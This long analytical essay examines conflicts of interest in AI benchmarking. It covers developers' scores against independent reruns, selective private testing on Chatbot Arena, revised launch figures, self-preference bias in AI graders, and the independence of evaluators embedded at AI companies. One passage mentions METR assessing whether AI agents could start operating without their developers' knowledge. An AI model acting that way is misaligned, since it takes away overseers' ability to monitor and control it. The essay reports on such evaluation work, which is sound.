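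A supporter of separation can answer that the table still lets developers pay for tasks, write drafts, build private tests and publish their methods. A developer that wants others to trust a benchmark also benefits from handing it over, because a win on a test it no longer controls is better advertising. Epoch AI's terms for its open problems show that a benchmark maker can take developers' money without giving one of them an exclusive advantage.

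A rule separating the roles would probably prevent some benchmarks from being made. OpenAI might have paid much less for FrontierMath, or nothing, if every rival could have used the problems on equal terms. Public money could replace part of the lost funding. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has long been funded jointly by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, and it keeps its sponsors out of the committees that oversee and review the research. A similar institute for benchmarks could commission hard mathematics problems and keep the answers from every developer, if a government agreed to pay its share.

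## How far these conflicts move the scores

The drawbacks of separating the roles are justified only if developers' conflicts of interest change scores enough to matter. Researchers have measured this effect for some roles but hardly at all for others.

### Running developers' tests again

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it picked the best model it had tested and looked up the score in the developer's papers or posts. The two scores never differed by more than chance would explain.

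| Model | Developer | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
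| Mistral Large | Mistral | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores are the developers' own, and six of them are higher than Epoch's.

Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, but the data support a slightly weaker claim. Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so this test would flag a published score only if it were about 4 to 6 points too high. Pooling the seven self-reported scores is more sensitive. They exceed Epoch's by 1.1 points on average, with a rough 95% interval from 1 point below to 3 points above. Developers as a group were evidently not adding five points to their GPQA scores, but they could have been adding one or two.

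Larger gaps have occurred even on this test. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts.

GPQA also leaves a developer little choice of harness. Its questions are public and a rerun is cheap, so anyone who inflated a score would risk quick exposure. Private tests lack that deterrent. A rerun also cannot detect contamination, because contamination raises Epoch's score as much as the developer's. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for benchmark questions that models can reproduce, and compares four Chinese models' ordinary scores on 20 benchmarks with scores that discount the leaks. It reports that contamination has recently become much worse.

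Gaps between developers' reported scores and outside re-runs are wider where the harness matters more. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scored 68% under Epoch's common harness.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader comparison from the research fellowship programme SPAR, found 194 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly.

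That average should be read with caution. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that AI models matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and that only 15 benchmarks had enough data. The project's own audit listed 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models. The same page gives an example with a gap of 0.2 points and calls it typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless a minority of cases have very large gaps.

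Developers' interests also can't explain the whole five points. An outside evaluator can get a low score by running a model badly. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own software interface and the standard one. Such mistakes rarely raise a score, so developers' scores would look inflated even if every developer were scrupulous. Outside evaluators also disagree with each other. Reuel and colleagues found that two organisations, neither of which had made Llama 3.2, listed its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, as 20.9% and 61.8%.

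A launch chart can make the problem worse by comparing a developer's well-tuned score with a rival's score taken from another source. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight gave results from rerunning all the compared models under the same set-up, while 22 copied some or all of the rival scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 included a third-party evaluation.

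### Choosing the best of many private tests

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

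*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on the Arena and published the score of only one. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from a university. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also competes on the Arena. They disclosed this and said that Cohere's experience with the ranking had prompted the study.

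As in the earlier example of 20 versions, a developer gains from publishing only its best score even if every version is identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, and each test misses it by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is about what the confidence intervals in the study, roughly ±20 points, imply. The expected value of the best of n tests is then

1,200 + 10 × cₙ

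where cₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two tests, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. A developer that tests its model once will get 1,200 on average, while one that tests 27 copies and publishes the best will get about 1,220.

In practice the versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points as well, the highest of the 27 measured scores will be about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead will come from better quality and the rest from luck.

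Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also reports two very different results from simulations, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. By the formula above, those gains would require spreads of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the random error in Arena scores.

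Arena, the company that runs the ranking, also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Its figure is plausible, since it corresponds to a random error of about 5 points per test. But a developer gets most of its publicity in launch week, before many new votes have arrived.

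Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies scored within each other's margin of error, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from that error. Arena had a better answer to the charge of favouritism, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and open to every developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

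Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena's planned changes included neither. Arena said it would state explicitly that developers may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label and could still expect to gain about 15 points from luck, if the random error were 10 points.

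The largest effect in the study came from access to the Arena's prompts. Developers receive more prompts when their models appear more often, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. To test how much the data helps, they trained three copies of a model with different shares of Arena material and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts. The copy trained without Arena material won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the training improved little except performance on Arena-style prompts.

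Arena replied that an AI model, not people, had judged those comparisons. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can gain a great deal by training on material similar to a test, though it provides no evidence that Google or OpenAI did so.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, soon after its 27 private tests. It advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for the Maverick model, enough for second place, but that score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them, according to Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

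Maverick is also in Epoch's GPQA comparison, where its published score was less than three points above Epoch's and passed the test. Anyone who judged Meta's reporting by that result would have been badly misled about its Arena score. The Arena votes were genuine, but they were for a different model from the one Meta released.

### Four versions of the Astra announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini compared a draft sent to journalists, archived copies of the announcement from that afternoon and evening, and the next day's version of the page. Several figures had changed, some twice.

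| Benchmark and model | First archived copy | Evening of 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
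| ExploitBench (OpenAI's version), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The change to Fable 5.1's score mattered most to the contest with Anthropic. Astra's lead on FrontierMath's hardest problems doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 within hours, then settled at about 14.6. These figures are consistent with a test of 41 problems, the number left in Tier 4 after Epoch's corrections and without the two public samples. On that basis, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34. Scores can easily differ by two or four problems between runs, but the final score was still less favourable to Anthropic than the first.

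Other changes went against OpenAI's interest. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. Doubling Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra look like a smaller advance in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was considering returning to the lower figure, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

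OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. It usually takes rivals' scores from published rankings. Vincent Sunn Chen, a specialist at the AI company Snorkel AI, also considered late changes normal but wanted companies to explain them. OpenAI's explanation is credible for most of the changes but less satisfying for the hallucination rate, which halved and then returned to its original value. Nobody outside OpenAI could check that rate, and the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that the company had not even published the number of questions in the test.

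The choice of harness affected the score much more than any of these revisions. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings, Astra's score was 98.6% in the press draft and 99.99% on the published page. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one. Even 63% was higher than the score of any other publicly released model, so OpenAI could still have claimed the lead with a score 37 points lower.

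An independent index gave a less favorable result. In the Korean press, 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, reported that Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 61, level with Sol and joint fifth among 202 models. Critics of the index argued that its benchmarks missed Astra's progress in long tasks and computer use. Using an outside evaluator removes the developer's stake in the scores, but the evaluator still has to choose what to measure.

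### AI graders and their relatives

A developer that designs a benchmark with an AI grader can choose one of its own models as the grader. Testing such graders for bias is hard because when one gives a high score to another of the developer's models, the score may simply reflect that model's quality.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared different graders' verdicts on the same answers. Models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) answered 194 prompts. A grader from each family then judged every pair of answers to each prompt in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in all. Each grader was a different model from the one that answered for its family, so none judged its own answers.

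Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other three, a bonus of 7.6 points. The bonus averaged 6.7 points across the four families, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. A cruder measure, comparing the support each grader gave its own family with the support it gave the others, would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at almost nothing, because Qwen's answers were better. The bonus remained when the researchers controlled for human ratings of the answers, although the human raters agreed with each other only two-thirds of the time.

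A bonus of that size can decide a ranking. It was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 ranking, where the median gap was 1.1 points. Familiarity may explain much of the bonus. Text from a grader's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, and adjusting for this reduced the measured bonus by 61%.

A designer can reduce the bias by giving the grader a checklist. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models mark one another's work against specific yes-or-no criteria. One part used programming problems with automatic tests, so the correct verdict was known. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio makes the effect look larger than it was, since GPT-5 got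 97% of its verdicts right overall and rarely passed anyone's failing code. But the finding shows that objective criteria aren't enough to remove the bias.

Pombal and colleagues also measured how much models favour themselves as graders on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations. They compared each grader's marks with the majority verdict of five models from different families, and adjusted for graders that were generally strict or lenient. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many, and a small Gemma model gave itself almost 11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5, and Llama 4 Maverick showed no bias in its own favour. GPT-5 also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an extra 2.0 points, so using GPT-5 as the grader would have shifted the gap between the two by only 2.6 points.

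Other experiments confirm that the bias varies greatly between models:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT and Claude graders favoured their own families, but Llama and Mistral graders did not.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found only small preferences, and a Qwen grader was 2.8 points harder on its own family than the other graders were.
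- In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 11 models that handle both images and text graded one another. The weakest gave itself 12.9 extra points, the largest bonus in the study.

The last of these also found that the average marks of the most lenient and the strictest grader were 32 points apart, while the best and worst models were 30 points apart. The choice of grader can therefore affect a score as much as the choice of model being tested, even without favouritism.

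### Sponsorship in medicine

AI researchers have only a few hundred cases to work with, whereas medical researchers have compared thousands of company-funded trials with trials that companies did not fund. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

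Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Some of the slant therefore came from how researchers described their findings.

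Yet the sponsored studies looked at least as sound on the usual checks. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report, and sponsored studies were better at hiding who had received which treatment. They concluded that the standard checks missed the source of the bias. Benchmarks could have the same weakness, since a developer can choose a test that suits it and then run that test impeccably.

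The review cannot show how much of the difference sponsorship caused. Before paying for a large trial, a company has usually seen enough early results to expect success, so even an honest sponsor would get favourable results more often than average. The review says that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but the data better support the wording of the journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), which says only that sponsored studies "have" more of them. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

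*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those industry funded with others. The study doesn't establish why the rates differ. Outside partners may restrain a sponsor, or companies may prefer to share the cost of their less promising trials.

### Which roles have the best evidence against them

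The roles rank as follows, from the strongest evidence that a developer's stake biases results to the weakest.

1. Competitor. Developers' own scores exceed outsiders' by several points on average, and the choice of harness or of the best private test can account for gaps of that size or more. The evidence covers many developers and benchmarks. Its main weakness is that outsiders sometimes run models badly.

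2. Promoter. Meta advertised a score from a version of Llama 4 that it did not release, and OpenAI could choose between two harnesses whose scores for Astra differed by 37 points. These are individual cases, but the habit looks general. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases from 2025, found 231 different benchmarks highlighted in them, and called these benchmarks "flexible narrative devices". Nobody has measured how far such choices mislead buyers.

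3. Designer. Controlled experiments show that a designer can gain several points by using its own model as the grader, which is better proof of cause than exists for promoters. But it applies only to benchmarks with AI graders, and there is little sign that designers tilt the tasks themselves. In December 2026 a rival's model led Google DeepMind's new reliability test, Humanity's First Exam, with 92.4%, as Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported.

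4. Owner. The Arena-Hard experiment shows how much a developer could gain by training on material like the test's. In the one case where outsiders could look for such a gain, OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, the results were inconclusive.

5. Auditor. Checking only one model's failures can reverse a ranking on paper, but nobody has measured this in a real audit. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, the rankings stayed similar. The auditor's place at the bottom of the list reflects missing data more than reassuring results.

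## Whether disclosure and evaluators paid by developers can be relied on

Conflicts of interest would matter less if readers corrected for them, or if outside evaluators caught errors even when the developer paid them. Researchers have tested both possibilities experimentally, though with jars of coins and polluting factories rather than AI benchmarks.

### Advice about jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, assigned students to be estimators or advisers in a task about the value of the coins in several jars. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more the closer their estimates were to its true value. Advisers could study the jar up close and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser suggested a value to an estimator.

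Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, and the rest when their estimator guessed high. The experimenters disclosed the incentive for high guesses to only some of the estimators. The table gives the averages to the nearest dollar.

| What the adviser was rewarded for | Advice | Estimator's guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 | $2 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 | $3 |
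| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they subtracted about $3 more from the advice. But the advice had risen by $4, so the estimators' guesses still rose. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, and may also feel that a warning gives them moral permission to exaggerate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports follow-up experiments on both explanations. It also reports that showing listeners the biased advice next to unbiased advice remedied their side of the problem.

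Other experiments have had more mixed results. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

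Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the disagreement over whether disclosure works and sided with those who doubt it. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Benchmark bias seldom involves such obvious deceit. An engineer who examines only the tasks that their own model failed can be right about every one of them and still bias the results, so readers who know who employs the engineer still have no lie to look for.

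### Whether experts read disclosures better

Students guessing at the coins in a jar are a poor stand-in for software engineers reading a benchmark audit. The students could not open the jar to count the coins, while an engineer may know the field, can often rerun the test, and can read what rival developers say about it. A developer also makes claims about its models many times a year, so it has a reputation to lose.

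Medicine is a closer comparison because its readers are professionals. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. When a summary named a company as the funder, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were when it named the US National Institutes of Health. However, the doctors marked down the rigorous trials as much as the weak ones. Leslie John and colleagues later ran an experiment at a medical journal in which some peer reviewers received the authors' full disclosures and others did not. Across more than 3,000 reviews, the disclosures made no detectable difference to the ratings.

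Experts overreacted in one study and did not react in the other. Don Moore, one of the coin-jar researchers, says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that this happens because readers can guess that an outside tie has influenced someone, but not by how much. Readers of a note saying that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath have the same problem.

Some benchmark disclosures are more useful because they include a number. When Epoch AI publishes separate scores for the problems OpenAI had seen and the problems it had not, readers get something close to the side-by-side comparison that helped in the 2011 experiment. A launch chart could offer a similar comparison by showing an outside evaluator's score next to the developer's. For many benchmarks, though, only the developer has published a score.

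Nobody has tested whether disclosure makes AI developers exaggerate more. Disclosure seems less likely to have this effect on scores that rivals can check than on private tests such as OpenAI's hallucination test for Astra.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

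Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One kept the ordinary system for two years. For the other, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- A random draw assigned an auditor to each factory.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
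- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks confirmed their figures.

The ordinary system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

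Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly at factories assigned to them by lot than at factories that had hired them. The new rules therefore changed how the same audit firms behaved, rather than only bringing in better ones.

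However, the trial changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the random draw, the central pay or the back-checks. Central pay might have achieved little if factories could still pick their auditors, and back-checks might have worked well even with factories paying. The effect of the bonus is also hard to isolate because, although it began a year after the other changes, every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the same time.

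There is also no evidence that benchmark evaluators make up results, as Gujarat's auditors did, so similar reforms would probably improve their accuracy by much less. An evaluator paid by a developer can still publish a score the developer would not have chosen, as Epoch AI did when it published its low FrontierMath score for o3 while under contract to OpenAI.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until about 1970 investors paid for the ratings, but since then the companies issuing the bonds have mostly paid. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave their top grade to huge numbers of securities built from American mortgages. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, Moody's later downgraded to junk 73% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade in 2006.

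This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because no one assigned the payment system at random. The agencies' models also relied on data from decades in which American house prices had never fallen sharply nationwide, so an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

An earlier episode better isolates the effect of payment. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P began charging for corporate bond ratings in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers, and rose to match them once S&P charged too. The increases were concentrated among bonds where S&P had more to gain, such as those with higher fees. Other things may have changed at S&P in 1974, but the timing fits well with the explanation that charging issuers raised its ratings.

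Disclosure did not prevent any of this, even though professional investors knew that issuers paid for ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate complex securities, much as the draw assigned auditors in Gujarat. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and issuers still choose their agencies.

### The finances of today's evaluators

METR has some of the strictest funding rules among organisations that test AI models. It depends mainly on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It can afford to turn these donations down because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

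But developers do give METR what it calls a significant amount of free use of their models, which is a form of payment. One run of PaperBench by o1 cost about $8,000, so fifty runs of a similar test would be worth $400,000. Early access to unreleased models is more valuable, because an evaluator cannot buy it elsewhere. A developer can withhold that access even though it can't cut METR's salaries.

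In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced the project's design and some smaller decisions. METR let companies withdraw without public notice and challenged relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but avoiding comparisons would defeat the purpose of a benchmark ranking.

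METR bans donations from AI developers, but the ban does not address personal ties to their staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. That judgement may be too harsh, because the pool of qualified people is small and METR disclosed the ties itself.

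Companies that make benchmarks tend to have closer commercial ties to developers:

- Scale AI, which owns SWE-Bench Pro, sells training data to developers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in it and hired its chief executive. Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro three months later. OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models led the ranking in early 2026, so there is no sign that the stake helped Meta.
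- Datacurve, which made DeepSWE, also sells coding data to developers. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put money into its $15 million funding round in 2025.
- Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses in September 2025. By that December, these sales were bringing in money at a rate of about $30 million a year. One of its main investors, Andreessen Horowitz, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI.

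All three companies sell to the developers they rank, so a ranking that angers a developer could lose them a sale. But a customer's rivals would object to favouritism, and a company that sells to many developers depends less on any one of them. SecureBio's rule that payment must never depend on results would prevent direct payment for good results, but a benchmark company could still worry that a poor ranking would lose it next year's contract.

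### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. These promises cover audits of companies, mostly about safety, and nobody has extended them to audits of benchmarks. But they are the most important current test of whether an evaluator can be independent of a developer that invited it in.

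Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Its reason for paying directly is that neither exists yet.

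Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and the two companies agreed in December 2025 to sell AI services together to banks, hospitals and governments. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they could damage their own firm's sales. Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI eight days before the Anthropic agreement, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a stake in a second developer.

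On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, the AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions in a letter with more than 100 signatories. The conditions include a ban on evaluators having other significant business with the developer, which would appear to rule out Accenture. The signatories also call for a time limit on the redaction process, for redactions to cover only matters such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and for evaluators' funding to be secure even after they publish unflattering findings.

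The money for a more independent arrangement seems to be available. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggested a pooled fund to which each leading company would give roughly $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year. Not all of that will go on evaluators' fees, but the amount suggests that the main obstacle is the lack of an organisation to run the fund.

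On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. That fear is reasonable, but the details that would help a rival are often the ones readers need to judge a risk.

Two days later, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic and that the company gave up its veto. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

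METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take much of the argument on trust.

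METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In a review published the same day, it accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence that METR is independent, since readers would have little reason to believe that of an evaluator that never contradicted its host. But it is only one case, and METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of whether the risks were low.

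A formal veto can matter less than it seems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block or redact it. Anthropic did neither, and they made only minor changes after its comments. The later review was not subject to a veto, yet the accompanying assessment lost most of its best evidence. But an evaluator that knows the developer has a veto may soften a report before submitting it, which a count of redactions would not show.

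OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

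Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from offhand remarks by mistaken employees, but it also lets the company influence whether Apollo can publish some of the most useful evidence an insider can collect.

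The table compares the main arrangements with the Gujarat reform.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can block or cut the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | A random draw | A central pool | The factory has no say, and the report goes to the regulator |
| METR's pilot with four developers | METR and each developer agree | METR's donors, with free access from developers | A developer could withdraw silently or redact its own information, but could not veto the report |
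| METR's review under Anthropic's older terms | Anthropic and METR agree | METR's donors | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic and METR agree | METR's donors, with access and workspace from Anthropic | Anthropic can redact but not veto, and METR can say that it did |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture agree | Anthropic | No common standard exists for what evaluators must report |

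In every AI case, the evaluator needs the developer's consent. Kalkar and colleagues argue more generally that developers set the terms of outside evaluation, whether they pay the evaluator or only give it access.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors, and for rechecking their work, is stronger than the evidence for disclosure. The Gujarat trial measured real audits over two years and found large effects. The disclosure experiments mostly used short, artificial tasks, and their results conflict.

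Back-checks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A benchmark's owner could have other engineers recheck a random fifth of an auditor's verdicts, without a new law or a central fund. If an auditor had ruled on 200 tasks and got ten wrong, rechecking 40 at random would catch at least one of the ten about 90% of the time. If the errors it found all helped the auditor's client, the owner could order a larger check. The sample would have to include tasks that the auditor had called sound, because a biased auditor can also help a client by not reporting faults.

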